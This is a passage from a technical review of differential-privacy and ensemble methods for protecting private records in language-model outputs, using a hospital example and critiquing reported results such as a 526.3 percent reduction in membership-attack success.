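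Lu and colleagues' experiment doesn't test SELENA, because their teacher is given the private answer to every case, whereas SELENA takes each answer from models that were not trained on that record. Their result does show that distillation alone doesn't remove the signal, and that weak attacks can make a student model look safe. Nobody has yet run an attack as sensitive as theirs on a language model distilled with SELENA's method.

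PATE's student doesn't depend on such tests, because its protection comes from the noise in the teachers' votes.

### A private model, a public model and a judge

Fu and colleagues' Ensemble Privacy Defense needs only one model with the private data. It answers each question in three steps:

1. The private model writes an answer. It is either a fine-tuned model or a model that searches the private documents.
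2. A public model answers the same question without the private data.
3. A third model, the judge, reads both answers and writes the one that the user sees.

The judge also receives each model's average loss on its own answer, because an unusually confident answer may indicate memorized text. Fu and colleagues instruct the judge to stay accurate while using general language and avoiding exact quotations and precise measurements (they print the instructions in an appendix).

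The private and public models were both versions of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, and the judge was a DeepSeek model with eight billion. On quiz questions from TriviaQA, the judge mixed the two models' answers about 70 percent of the time, chose the private model's answer 20 percent of the time, and chose the public model's 10 percent of the time.

#### What a reduction of 526.3 percent means

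The abstract reports that the defence reduces the success of membership attacks by up to 27.8 percent for fine-tuned models and up to 526.3 percent for models that search documents. These can't be ordinary reductions, because an attack's success can't fall by more than 100 percent. The paper's tables suggest that the percentages compare how much each defence lowered the average AUC of seven attacks.

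| | No defence | Best alternative defence | Ensemble Privacy Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document search: average AUC | 0.571 | 0.560 | 0.503 |
| Reduction | – | 1.9% | 11.9% |
| Fine-tuning: average AUC over two datasets | 0.593 | 0.529 | 0.511 |
| Reduction | – | 10.8% | 13.8% |

The new defence reduced the AUC by 11.9 percent for document search and 13.8 percent for fine-tuning, compared with 1.9 percent and 10.8 percent for the alternative. The headline figures of 526.3 percent and 27.8 percent are the differences, 10 and 3 percentage points, divided by the alternative's reductions. The 526.3 percent figure is so large mostly because the alternative achieved so little for document search.

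Even these averages make the defence look better than it was. An attacker can reverse the scores, so an AUC further below 0.5 means less protection. On fine-tuned models, the likelihood ratio attack had an AUC of 0.452 without a defence and 0.230 with one. Reversing the scores raises these to 0.548 and 0.770, so the defended system was more vulnerable to the reversed attack. The attacker could learn whether to reverse the scores by testing the attack on a similar system whose training data they knew.

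Reversing every AUC below 0.5 on TriviaQA changes the averages considerably. The defence then lowers the average from 0.69 to 0.61 for fine-tuning and from 0.64 to 0.58 for document search. This is an improvement, but the attacks still do clearly better than guessing.

The true-positive rates are more favourable. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the attacks found an average of 8.3 percent of fine-tuning data members without the defence and 1.4 percent with it. For document search, the rate fell from 4.7 to 2.2 percent. These figures don't include reversed attacks.

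The results on the other dataset, a collection of news articles, add little because the average AUC was only 0.513 without any defence, so there was hardly any leakage to prevent. The undefended success rates of all seven attacks on news also match those for document search on TriviaQA to three decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

#### What the judge can and can't hide

The defence kept most of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. It answered 33.2 percent of quiz questions with exactly the right words, compared with 35.6 percent for what appears to be the undefended model. The two alternative defences scored 26.9 and 20.7 percent.

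However, quiz questions are a favourable test. Their answers are in Wikipedia, so the public model could probably answer many of them already. It would have no information about Ana, and the judge would have to choose between the private model's answer and a guess. Choosing the private answer would reveal the fact, while choosing the guess would mean the hospital gained little from training on its notes.

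The experiments also don't show how much the public model contributes. Fu and colleagues varied the size of the judge, the number of documents and the amount of added noise, but they didn't test a judge that only rewrote the private model's answer. The instructions to be vague may account for much of the effect.

Vagueness protects private data less well when the question is short and factual. If an attacker describes Ana's case and asks whether the patient received methotrexate, a useful answer has to be yes or no, and rewording can't hide which it is. None of the seven attacks used questions designed to get past the judge in this way.

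## Noisy aggregation that protects examples and documents in the prompt

Splitting private records among several prompts makes attacks harder, but a privacy guarantee also requires adding noise when the answers are combined. On tasks with a few fixed labels, noisy answers can be almost as accurate as ordinary ones, but free-text answers lose more accuracy. The hardest case is a service that searches for the records closest to each question, because its privacy guarantee weakens as people ask more questions.

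### One query per group

Most of these methods follow a scheme called sample-and-aggregate. Wu, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, describe four steps:

1. Divide the private examples or retrieved documents into groups that share no records.
2. Write one prompt per group, containing its records and the user's question.
3. Run the model once on each prompt.
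4. Combine the answers with noise and release only the result.

The model doesn't change, so an operator can use a commercial model through its ordinary interface. Ana's note is in only one group, so it can affect only one of the answers that step 4 combines. The methods differ mainly in whether they release a label, a set of keywords, or one token at a time.

### Noisy votes on labels

Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues, who tested 50 prompts without noise, also developed PromptPATE, which adapts PATE's noisy vote to prompts. In *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), they wrote 200 prompts with one private example each and used the prompts' noisy votes to label up to 500 public texts. One of the labelled texts then became the example in a single "student" prompt. They chose it by testing candidates on other texts labelled by the same vote, because testing on private data would have leaked more.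 Users query only the student prompt, so their questions cause no further privacy loss.

Wu and colleagues' method, DP-ICL, answers users directly. For each question, it draws a new random sample of private examples and divides them among ten prompts, with four examples in each. It counts the model's answers to these prompts as votes and adds Gaussian noise to the counts. Its ε covers 10,000 questions in total.

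Both teams got the results below with GPT-3 Babbage, an old and fairly small OpenAI model. For PromptPATE, the noisy column shows the student prompt's accuracy.

| Method and task | ε | No private examples | With noise | Vote without noise | Ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptPATE, film reviews | 0.18 | 76.3% | 88.8% | 90.0% | 93.8% |
| PromptPATE, news topics | 0.25 | 62.0% | 71.7% | 72.8% | 78.2% |
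| PromptPATE, encyclopedia entries | 0.19 | 44.2% | 80.3% | 81.6% | 85.6% |
| PromptPATE, types of question | 0.28 | 40.7% | 52.8% | 57.6% | 58.7% |
| DP-ICL, film reviews | 1 | 86.6% | 92.0% | 92.9% | 91.9% |
| DP-ICL, news topics | 1 | 52.6% | 75.5% | 82.2% | 68.8% |
| DP-ICL, types of question | 1 | 23.0% | 24.5% | 26.3% | 27.0% |

The last column uses a different baseline for each method. PromptPATE's is the best of 200 private examples, while DP-ICL's is an average over randomly chosen prompts, whose results varied widely on news topics. DP-ICL's loss on news topics shrinks to about one point at ε = 3. On types of question, DP-ICL gains little because the model barely learned that task from examples even without noise.

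PromptPATE's very small values of ε come from strong agreement among the 200 prompts. Duan and colleagues think the prompts may agree because they all use the same model. As with PATE, a privacy loss that depends on the actual votes is itself private information. The public texts don't have to resemble the private ones closely. With news articles as the public texts and encyclopedia entries as the private ones, accuracy was 74.6 percent, compared with 44.2 percent without examples.

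Random sampling is what lets DP-ICL answer 10,000 questions with only ten votes on each. If an answer has a privacy loss of ε for a record that is certain to be in a prompt, and the record has only a probability γ of being there, the loss falls to

$$\varepsilon' = \log\left(1 + \gamma\,(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)\right)$$

DP-ICL uses about 40 of up to 8,000 examples per question, so the sampled fraction γ can be as low as 1 in 200. An answer with ε = 1 for the sample then has an ε of only 0.0086 for the full set, because the attacker doesn't know whether the record was in the sample.

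#### Using probabilities instead of votes

A prompt that gives "refer" a probability of 0.51 casts the same vote as one that gives it 0.99. Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues (2026), in *Private PoEtry*, keep this information. They put one private example in each prompt and add up the log-probabilities that the prompts give each label. To limit any one example's influence, they don't let a log-probability fall below −γ (here a limit they choose, not the sampling rate). They then draw the label at random:

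$$\Pr[\text{label } i] \;\propto\; \exp\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\gamma}\sum_j \max(\log p_{ij},\, -\gamma)\right)$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that prompt *j* gives label *i*. The random draw takes the place of added noise. On encyclopedia entries, with Qwen3-4B and ε = 4, accuracy was as follows.

| Private examples | No examples | Noisy vote | Limited log-probabilities | Ordinary prompt |
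|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.2% | 46.3% | 87.3% | 89.9% |
| 25 | 71.2% | 85.7% | 88.0% | 92.0% |

With eight examples, the noisy vote did worse than using no examples. This is surprising because one noisy vote at ε = 4 needs Laplace noise with a scale of only half a vote, which would rarely change the winner. The test presumably used much more noise, so a better-tuned vote might close some of the gap. With 25 examples, the two methods were already close.

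Romijnders and colleagues also ran a membership attack on their method. Without protection, the attack's AUC was between 0.57 and 0.64 on three classification tasks and 0.94 on arithmetic problems. At ε = 1, it was between 0.50 and 0.54 on all four tasks.

### Keywords and a fresh answer

Written answers are rarely identical, so Wu and colleagues use the most frequent words in them, as does the defence that Kulkarni and colleagues tested. But Wu and colleagues choose these words privately before the model writes a new answer from them.

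Wu and colleagues tested this on questions about scanned documents, using 100 prompts with one private example each and a privacy budget covering 100 questions. They scored answers by how many words they shared with the correct ones, on a scale up to 100. The score was 19.1 with no examples, 59.9 at ε = 1 and 62.4 without noise. An ordinary prompt with one example scored 50.7. On summaries of chat conversations, the best keyword method scored 40.0 at ε = 1, compared with 35.3 with no examples and 43.3 for an ordinary prompt. A different method released a noisy average of the replies' embeddings and picked the closest of several public candidate sentences. It did much worse on the scanned documents, scoring 37.8.

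In the first test, agreement was easy because the user supplied the document that contained the answer, and the private examples only showed the model how to respond. Agreement is harder for the hospital's service because the answer is in the private records.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, adapted the method to this case:

1. Retrieve the 80 documents closest to the question, and have the model answer once from each.
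2. Count how many answers contain each word, and rank the words by their counts.
3. Look for a large drop in the ranking, choosing where to cut with some randomness.
4. Run a noisy test of whether the drop at the cut is larger than two.
5. If it passes, release all the words above the cut. If it fails, release none.
6. Have the model write the final answer from the question and the released words alone.

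The threshold is two because replacing one document changes one answer, which can lower one word's count by one and raise another's by one. If the drop is larger than two, no single document could have changed which words are above the cut, so the operator can release those words unaltered. Suppose "prednisone" occurs in 46 of the 80 answers, "steroid" in 41 and the next word in 12. The drop of 29 will almost certainly pass. If only Ana's note mentions methotrexate, it occurs in one answer and stays far below the cut.

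The method improved answers only modestly. On 100 questions people had typed into a search engine, a Llama model with three billion parameters scored 21.7 for word overlap without documents, 22.6 at ε = 2 and 25.2 at ε = 8. On 100 trivia questions, the score rose from 55.1 to 56.9 at ε = 5. With so few questions, differences of one or two points could be due to chance. At ε = 1 on the search questions, the method often did no better than the model without documents, partly because the noisy test failed more often. Ordinary retrieval generally did better on these questions, although the method nearly matched it at ε = 3 with a 32-billion-parameter model.

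Performance also depends on the number of documents. It hardly changed between 10 and 40 documents, rose between 40 and 80, and then levelled off. The hospital retrieves only four records per question, which is far too few for this method.

Even with 80, the guarantee rules out some of what doctors want from the service. Doctors can learn how patients with sarcoidosis usually respond to a drug, because many notes support the answer. But a doctor who asks which drug Ana takes can't get a reliable answer if only her note contains it, because the noise has to prevent answers that depend on one note. The experiments were a favourable test because they drew on Wikipedia, where several passages often contain the same fact.

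### Noisy text, one token at a time

The third approach aggregates at every token. Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, reduce the cost by protecting only what the private documents add to a public model's predictions. Their method writes each token as follows:

1. Run the model once for each of *B* private documents and once with no document, and collect the scores for the next token.
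2. Subtract the scores of the run without a document from those of each private run. Limit every difference to between −*C* and *C*.
3. Average the limited differences and add them to the scores of the run without a document.
4. Keep roughly the top 100 tokens according to the run without a document, and draw one of them at temperature τ.

The random draw supplies the noise, as in Romijnders and colleagues' method. Unlike ordinary sampling, this draw gives a useful privacy guarantee, because step 2 limits each document's effect. The shortlist in step 4 reveals nothing about the private documents because it doesn't depend on them. It extends slightly past the top 100 to include tokens that the private documents could have moved into that group.

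For a text of *T* tokens, the total privacy loss is at most

$$\rho = \frac{T\,C^2}{2B^2\tau^2}$$

Here ρ is a different measure of privacy loss, which converts to ε by $\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$. Doubling the number of documents cuts ρ to a quarter if nothing else changes.

With 500 tokens, 31 documents, a temperature of 1.1, ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁶, *C* is about 2.5. One document can change the relative odds of any two tokens by at most 16 percent at each step. If all 31 documents shift the odds in the same direction, they can change them nearly a hundredfold. The method therefore suppresses information that appears in only one document while preserving what the documents have in common.

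Vinod and colleagues used a model with 1.1 billion parameters to write 1,000 imitations of hospital discharge notes. They scored the collection's resemblance to real notes out of 100. Without private documents, the best score was 68.6.

| Documents per text | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 66.9 | 72.0 |
| 31 | 69.2 | 75.0 |

At ε = 1 the private notes therefore added almost nothing. The best earlier method of this kind needed 127 documents per text to reach 70.1 at ε = 10, and at ε = 1 it couldn't produce any text. The extra runs still add computation, since 31 documents require 32 runs of the model for every token.

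Each document contributed to only one text, so these values of ε cover the whole collection. A question-answering service would use the same document in many answers, and the privacy losses would add up.

*From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of privacy accounting for retrieval, describes another way to save privacy budget. The DPSparseVoteRAG system splits the retrieved documents into groups that vote on each token. It first runs a noisy test of whether the groups support the token the model would have written without any documents. If they do, the system writes that token and skips the private vote, which would use more of the budget. This helps with grammar and common phrases, but the system mostly needed ε of 10 or more per answer to beat a model with no documents.

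DPSparseVoteRAG assigns documents to groups at random, which lets its developers prove that one document changes at most one vote. If the system grouped documents by rank instead, removing Ana's note would move every document below it up one place and could change many groups.

### No sampling discount for the nearest documents

Retrieval lacks the privacy advantage that DP-ICL gets from random sampling. Suppose the hospital picked 80 of its 10,000 notes at random for each question. Ana's note would have a 0.8% chance of being picked, which would reduce the ε for her note from 1 to 0.014 per answer. A search picks the closest notes instead. If an attacker asks about a case like Ana's, her note is practically certain to be among the 80, so its ε stays at 1.

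Zhang points out that an operator can't claim the privacy gain from random sampling by dividing the number of retrieved documents by the size of the database. That gain requires choosing documents independently of the data, which ranking them by similarity doesn't do.

The operator could draw a random sample of the database first and search only within it. This restores the reduction in privacy loss from random sampling, but the sample will probably miss the few documents a question needs. In one experiment that Zhang reviews, this method did worse than using no documents. Kulkarni and colleagues note that random examples chosen without a search can be no better than no examples.

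### From one answer to a hundred

The stated ε for many of the retrieval systems covers a single answer. Zhang calculates the total privacy loss after 100 answers, both by adding up the losses from each answer and by using the tightest bound that holds for every method with the stated guarantee.

| Guarantee for one answer | Total ε by simple addition | Total ε by the best general bound |
|---|---|---|
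| ε = 1, δ = 0 | 100 | 83.5 |
| ε = 2, δ = 0.0001 | 200 | About 192 |
| ε = 10, δ = 0.0001 | 1,000 | Almost exactly 1,000 |

For the noisy vote with ε = 0.2 per answer, allowing a small δ reduced the total ε for 100 answers from 20 to 11.8. This reduction nearly disappears at the larger ε values that retrieval systems use. A more detailed analysis of a particular method might give a lower total, but Zhang found no such analysis for the systems that state ε per answer.

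A total ε of 200 gives no practical protection. If the ε values of the answers are simply added, a total of 1 over 100 questions allows only 0.01 per answer. Tang, Wang and colleagues' keyword method for retrieval already performed poorly at 1 per answer.

#### A budget for each document

Most questions don't retrieve Ana's note, so counting all of them against its privacy budget is wasteful. A system called MURAG gives each document its own budget, enough for $M$ answers. Each answer counts against the budget of every document that passes a fixed relevance threshold for the question. Once a document's budget runs out, the system ignores that document. If each answer has a privacy loss of $\varepsilon_q$, the total loss for any document is at most $M\varepsilon_q$, however many questions people ask.

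The drawback is that the most useful documents disappear first. In MURAG's main experiments, *M* was 1 and the total ε was 10. If a document is relevant to a share *p* of questions, and the questions are independent, the chance that it is still available for question *t* is

$$(1 - p)^{t-1}$$

A document relevant to 1 percent of questions has an even chance of lasting about 70 questions, but that number falls below three if the document is relevant to a quarter of questions. A single question from an attacker about Ana's case would also remove her note from every later answer, including answers to her own doctors. Benchmarks with unrelated questions make this loss look small, but doctors may ask several questions about the same patient.

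#### Paying once

An operator can also use the whole privacy budget before the first question, by releasing a noisy version of the database and answering every question from it alone. The privacy loss then stays the same for any number of questions. DP-SynRAG, another system in Zhang's survey, does this with synthetic documents at ε = 10.

*Differentially Private Datastore Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Inference* (Abouelenein and Torki, 2026) applies noisy aggregation to labels. The method sorts the private examples into buckets of similar texts and counts the labels in each bucket. It repeats this with several independent sets of buckets, adds Laplace noise to all the counts and releases them. To label a new text, the service finds its bucket in each set, adds up the noisy counts and picks the label with the highest total. With ten sets, one record changes ten counts by one each, so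 ε = 5 requires noise with a scale of two. Over seven datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 2.6 percent at ε = 5, and a membership attack was right 53.6 percent of the time.

Noisy aggregation works because noisy counts are enough to choose a label. If the noisy version of a database leaves out a detail, that detail can't be used to answer any later question.

### What a reported ε can leave out

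Most of the guarantees protect one document, so they are weaker for a patient with several. Zhang uses a general bound under which δ can worsen much faster than ε. If Ana has five notes and one answer has ε = 2 and δ = 0.0001 for each note, her guarantee is ε = 10 and δ = 0.34. If ε is 10 per note instead, two notes are enough to push δ above 1, and the bound then guarantees nothing. A specific method may protect her better than this, but its developers would have to prove it. The hospital could merge each patient's notes into one document, although this would change what the search finds.

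Adding noise to the answer doesn't protect the notes if the service also displays the ones it used, as many retrieval systems do. Anyone who sees Ana's note knows that it is in the database.

Good results against an attack don't make up for a weak guarantee either. Attacks on two retrieval systems with ε = 10 had reported AUCs between 0.45 and 0.53, compared with 0.61 to 0.66 without protection. But a guarantee of ε = 10 allows an AUC as high as 0.99995, while ε = 1 allows 0.73. The guarantee therefore doesn't explain the low AUCs, which are evidence only about those particular attacks. Zhang also points out that the member and non-member documents in both tests came from different populations, the same flaw that undermined many tests on training data.

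### Recovering the vote counts

A noisy vote hides the vote counts only as long as people don't repeat the question too often. The attack on PATE by Wang and colleagues reconstructs them as follows:

1. Ask the same question many times, and record how often each option wins.
2. Start with a guess at the vote counts, and calculate how often each option would win with those counts and the known amount of noise.
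3. Adjust the guess repeatedly to bring the calculated rates closer to the observed ones.
4. Raise or lower all the counts equally until they add up to the number of models. This step is necessary because the rates depend only on the differences between counts.

With two options, a formula replaces steps 2 and 3. If the options have *a* and *b* votes, and each count gets Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the first option wins with probability

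$$\Phi\left(\frac{a-b}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the bell curve. Suppose the hospital has 50 fixed prompts and σ is 10. If prednisone wins 70 percent of the time, its lead must be about 7.4 votes, so the vote was roughly 29 to 21. A hundred repetitions would usually be enough to estimate each count to within two votes. DP-ICL draws new examples for every question, so an attacker there would recover the typical split, not one fixed set of votes.

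The guarantee for the private examples still holds after such an attack. The attacker calculates the counts from noisy answers, and no calculation on those answers can reveal more about any one record than their total ε allows. The guarantee doesn't cover the split itself, or what the split reveals about the person in the question.

A smaller privacy budget doesn't reliably prevent the attack. In tests with 10,000 repetitions, the total ε was roughly between 1 and 12, and the attacks with a lower ε were often more accurate. Wang and colleagues also argue that limiting the number of questions would hinder legitimate users, who may need to ask as many as an attacker. PromptPATE avoids the problem for its users because they query only the student prompt, not the ensemble.

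## Private text generation from fine-tuned ensembles

Generated text is harder to protect than a single label because each token can reveal something about the private data and influences the tokens after it. A privacy guarantee has to cover the whole sequence, even when an attacker bases new prompts on earlier replies.

Another difficulty is the number of options in each vote. For a vote on "refer" or "do not refer", the operator adds noise to two counts. GPT-2, which all the text-generation experiments in this section use, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and noise strong enough to hide one record can exceed most of their probabilities. *Submix* (Ginart, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) tested two ensembles that added noise like this, including a version of PATE. On a small privacy budget, neither predicted even a single token better than a public model.

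Suppose the hospital has again fine-tuned models on its 10,000 notes, and users see only the text of the replies. Researchers usually score such systems by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

### Mixing private and public predictions

Ginart and colleagues' own method, SubMix, adds no noise to the predictions. It relies on the randomness of sampling and on help from a public model:

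1. Divide the private text into parts, keeping each person's text in one part.
2. Split each part into two halves, and fine-tune a copy of the public model on each half.
3. For each new token, compare the predictions of the two copies in each part. The more they differ, the more weight the public model gets.
4. Average the results over all the parts and draw the token from the mixture.

The two halves of a part contain text from different people, so a prediction that only one copy makes may come from one person's text. If only the copy trained on Ana's note predicts "methotrexate", SubMix relies mainly on the public model for that token.

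SubMix also gives each part a privacy budget. At every token, it calculates how much the final probabilities would change without that part and subtracts the result from the part's budget. When any part's budget runs out, the public model generates all text from then on.

On Wikipedia text, the public model had a perplexity of 37.5 and an ordinary fine-tuned model had 20.0. SubMix had 26.9 over 1,024 tokens, with a stated privacy loss of 2. That loss is a Rényi divergence, so it is not equivalent to an ε of 2. Ginart and colleagues' conversion formula gives an ε of about 13.5 at δ = 0.00001, which is a very weak guarantee in theory. The guarantee also allows the point at which SubMix stops using the private models to depend on the private data, so that point can reveal something about the data too.

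### Why PMixED drifts towards the public model

*Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024) introduced PMixED, which has a standard differential privacy guarantee that the operator sets in advance. The operator divides the private data into *N* separate sets and fine-tunes one model on each. For every token, PMixED picks a few of these models at random, moves each one's probabilities towards the public model's, averages the results and samples from the average. If it picks none, it samples from the public model alone.

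The move towards the public model is a weighted mixture,

$$\bar p_i = \lambda_i\, p_i + (1-\lambda_i)\, p_{\text{public}}$$

where $p_i$ contains the private model's probabilities. PMixED uses the largest weight $\lambda_i$ that keeps the mixture within a set distance *r* of the public model. It measures distance by Rényi divergence,

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\log \sum_x Q(x)\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

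which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. A larger α puts more emphasis on the tokens whose probabilities differ most. PMixED applies the limit in both directions, with *P* and *Q* swapped.

To fix the guarantee in advance, the operator has to decide how many tokens *T* the system will ever write, and each token gets an equal share of the total budget $\varepsilon_G$. Without the random picking, the allowed distance is

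$$r = \frac{1}{4(\alpha-1)}\,\log\!\left(1 + N\left(e^{(\alpha-1)\,\varepsilon_G/T} - 1\right)\right)$$

so a longer planned output means a smaller distance. Suppose the hospital's doctors nearly always choose methotrexate in a situation where the public model expects another drug. All 50 of the hospital's models give methotrexate a probability of 0.90, and the public model gives it 0.05. With α = 2 and a total budget of 2 in the Rényi measure, PMixED would do the following.

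| Planned output | Weight on the private models | Released probability of methotrexate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 11% | 0.145 |
| 1,000 tokens | 4.0% | 0.084 |
| 10,000 tokens | 1.3% | 0.061 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 0.13% | 0.051 |

All 50 models make the same prediction here, so no single note could be responsible for it. PMixed still suppresses the prediction because it limits how far a prediction can be from the public model's, no matter how many private models agree.

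The method works reasonably well at moderate lengths. With 80 models, ε = 8 and 1,024 tokens, its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 31.95, compared with 38.63 for the public model and 25.11 for an ordinary fine-tuned one. This was about one point better than DP-SGD, the standard way of adding noise during training. But with total privacy budgets between 2 and 4, its perplexity was close to the public model's.

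PMixED's guarantee covers a whole set of records at once. If the hospital put all of Ana's notes in the same set, the stated ε would apply to her as a person, however many notes she had.

#### Charging for what each token reveals

In *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024) introduced a new version of their method, AdaPMixED, which calculates the privacy loss separately for each token. It compares the averaged probabilities with what they would be without each private model in turn, and counts the largest difference as the privacy loss. Tokens for which the models give similar probabilities therefore add very little to the total.

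In a test on 9,728 tokens, this change reduced ε from 4.40 to 0.96. It also allowed more weight on the private models, which improved perplexity from 38.1 to 31.4. AdaPMixED also runs a noisy check before each token and uses only the public model when the private models differ from it too much. The check reduced ε further, to 0.92.

AdaPMixED generated 99,840 tokens at ε = 5.25, with a perplexity of 29.99. At that length, the original PMixED was identical to the public model.

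However, nobody knows ε until the system has answered, so the hospital couldn't promise its patients a particular value. Stopping when the total ε reached a limit would itself leak information. The hospital would also have to add noise to the final ε before publishing it, as with PATE's data-dependent accounting.

### Noise that depends on disagreement

Under PAC (probably approximately correct) privacy, an answer also reveals little private information when the models agree, but the operator can state the privacy guarantee in advance. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) developed a version for classifiers that answer long series of questions. In September 2026, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani extended it to text.

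The hospital would first assign each note at random to exactly 64 of 128 subsets. It would then fine-tune one model on each subset, using LoRA to reduce the computation needed. Because each note is in half the subsets, the resulting ensemble is neither a split ensemble nor a shared-data one.

The hospital then picks one of the 128 models at random and keeps the choice secret. Only this model's votes, with noise, determine the replies. The other 127 are there to show how much each reply depends on the choice. The system writes each token as follows:

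1. The public model lists its 200 most likely next tokens.
2. All 128 models vote for one token from the list.
3. If the vote is unanimous, the system releases that token without noise.
4. Otherwise, it calculates how much noise the disagreement requires and adds it to the secret model's vote.
5. It releases whichever of the tokens with at least one vote now has the highest value.
6. It updates its estimate of what an attacker could have learned, adds the token to the text and starts again.

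A unanimous vote needs no noise because the reply would have been the same whichever model the hospital had picked.

#### The noise rule

The system represents a vote as a list of numbers, with a one for the chosen token and zeros for the rest. It calculates the covariance of the 128 lists, which describes the directions in which they vary and by how much. If the variance in direction *i* is $v_i$, then limiting the leakage to *b* requires Gaussian noise in that direction with variance

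$$\frac{\sqrt{v_i}\,\sum_j \sqrt{v_j}}{2b}$$

Here *b* is a limit on mutual information, the average amount by which the output improves an attacker's knowledge of the secret. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

When only two tokens get votes, there is only one direction. If a share *p* of the models votes for one of the tokens, the standard deviation of the noise is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{b}}$$

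and the system releases the secret model's choice with probability $\Phi\!\left(1/(\sigma\sqrt{2})\right)$, where Φ is again the cumulative distribution of the bell curve. For an even split of 64 to 64, that probability is 64 percent at $b = 2^{-4}$ and 50.2 percent at $b = 2^{-16}$. At $b = 2^{-32}$, the main setting in the experiments, it is 50.001 percent.

At that setting, the outcome of a lopsided vote is also random. If 127 models vote for prednisone and one votes for methotrexate, the system releases methotrexate about half the time, because σ is about 5,800, far larger than the difference between the two votes. A noisy majority vote would almost never release methotrexate, because it adds up all the votes and a single one counts for little.

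#### Tracking what an attacker could know

Every reply may slightly change which of the 128 models an attacker suspects. The system therefore keeps a probability $P(s)$ for each model *s*, starting at 1/128, and updates it after every token:

$$P_t(s) \;\propto\; P_{t-1}(s)\,\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\,(R_t - M_t(s))^{\top}\,\Sigma_t^{+}\,(R_t - M_t(s))\right)$$

$R_t$ is the noisy vote, $M_t(s)$ is the vote of model *s*, and $\Sigma_t^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of the noise covariance, which scales differences by the size of the noise. A model whose vote was closer to the noisy result becomes more probable.

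The next noise calculation weights the models by these probabilities. Suppose an attacker has narrowed the secret down to two of the 128 models and finds a question on which one of the two votes for methotrexate and the other 127 models vote for prednisone. Equal weights would make the vote nearly unanimous, so the system would add too little noise. The correct weights are one half for each of the two candidates, which makes the vote an even split, as it is for the attacker, and the noise variance 32 times as large.

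The tracked probabilities are calculated for an attacker who sees the noisy vote. Real attackers see only the resulting token, so they can't know more than an attacker who sees the vote.

#### Sampling with shared random numbers

Sampling could make the models appear to disagree even when their predictions are the same. Two identical models that give prednisone and methotrexate each a probability of one half would produce different tokens half the time. The system would then add noise for a difference unrelated to the private data.

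Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani avoid this by giving every model the same random numbers. For each token *v* on the list, the system draws one number $u_v$ from a Gumbel distribution, and model *i* votes for the token with the highest value of

$$\frac{\log p_i(v)}{\tau} + u_v$$

where τ is the temperature. Each model's vote is still a proper random sample from its own probabilities for the listed tokens, but models with similar probabilities usually pick the same token. The random numbers don't depend on the secret, so an attacker learns nothing from them.

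Greedy decoding is simpler than shared sampling, but with GPT-2 it soon produces loops. In 256-token replies, a score for repeated three-token sequences was 0.825 with greedy decoding and 0.05 with shared sampling, compared with 0.047 in human-written text. Loops also make privacy look easier to achieve than it is, because all the models tend to predict the same continuation of a loop.

### The bound over a million tokens

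Zhu and colleagues proved that the leakage from successive outputs adds up, even if an attacker chooses each question after reading the earlier answers. Generating a reply amounts to answering a series of such questions, each containing the tokens released so far, so a reply of *T* tokens leaks at most *bT* nats, where *b* is the limit per token.

Each note is in half the subsets, so an attacker starts with a 50 percent chance of guessing correctly whether Ana's note is in the secret one. If *q* is the attacker's chance of guessing correctly after reading the replies, then

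$$q\ln(2q) + (1-q)\ln\bigl(2(1-q)\bigr) \;\le\; bT$$

At $2^{-32}$ nats per token, a million tokens leak at most about 0.00023 nats. When *q* is close to one half, the left side is roughly $2(q-\tfrac12)^2$. So *q* can exceed one half by at most the square root of 0.000116, or 0.0108, and an attacker can be right at most 51.08 percent of the time.

A million tokens is 5,000 replies of 200 tokens. While the limit is close to 50 percent, its excess over 50 percent grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so four million tokens would roughly double that excess. The limit reaches 73.1 percent, the same as for ε = 1, after about 477 million tokens.

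Zhu and colleagues tested the bound on an image classifier, with an attacker who knew all the models and drew the best possible conclusion from the answers. After a million random questions at $2^{-32}$, the attacker was right 49.85 percent of the time. At $2^{-12}$, where the bound allows certainty, the attacker was right every time after 600,000 questions. Agreement among the models was therefore not enough to stop the attacker without the noise.

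Because there were only 128 possible secrets, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani could also measure the leakage from text directly, by calculating how much uncertainty about the secret remained in the tracked probabilities at the end. Over sessions of 4,096 tokens at somewhat looser settings, the measured leakage was about 17 percent of the total counted by the privacy accounting. The models disagreed on about the same share of tokens, which probably explains the gap, because tokens on which all the models agree leak nothing but still count towards the total.

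### Accuracy and speed

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani tested their method with the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on 2,048 Wikipedia articles and 16 canaries. They gave the system real text and counted how often it released the token that actually came next.

| | Greedy decoding | Shared sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | 38.2% | 25.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on all the articles | 43.9% | 31.5% |
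| PAC-private generation at $2^{-32}$ | 42.4% | 30.6% |
| Share of the fine-tuning gain kept | 74% | 84% |

Most of the lost accuracy came from training on only half the articles, and very little came from the noise. Under greedy decoding, all 128 models made the same prediction at 83.4 percent of positions. Tightening the leakage limit from $2^{-4}$ to $2^{-32}$ hardly changed the accuracy.

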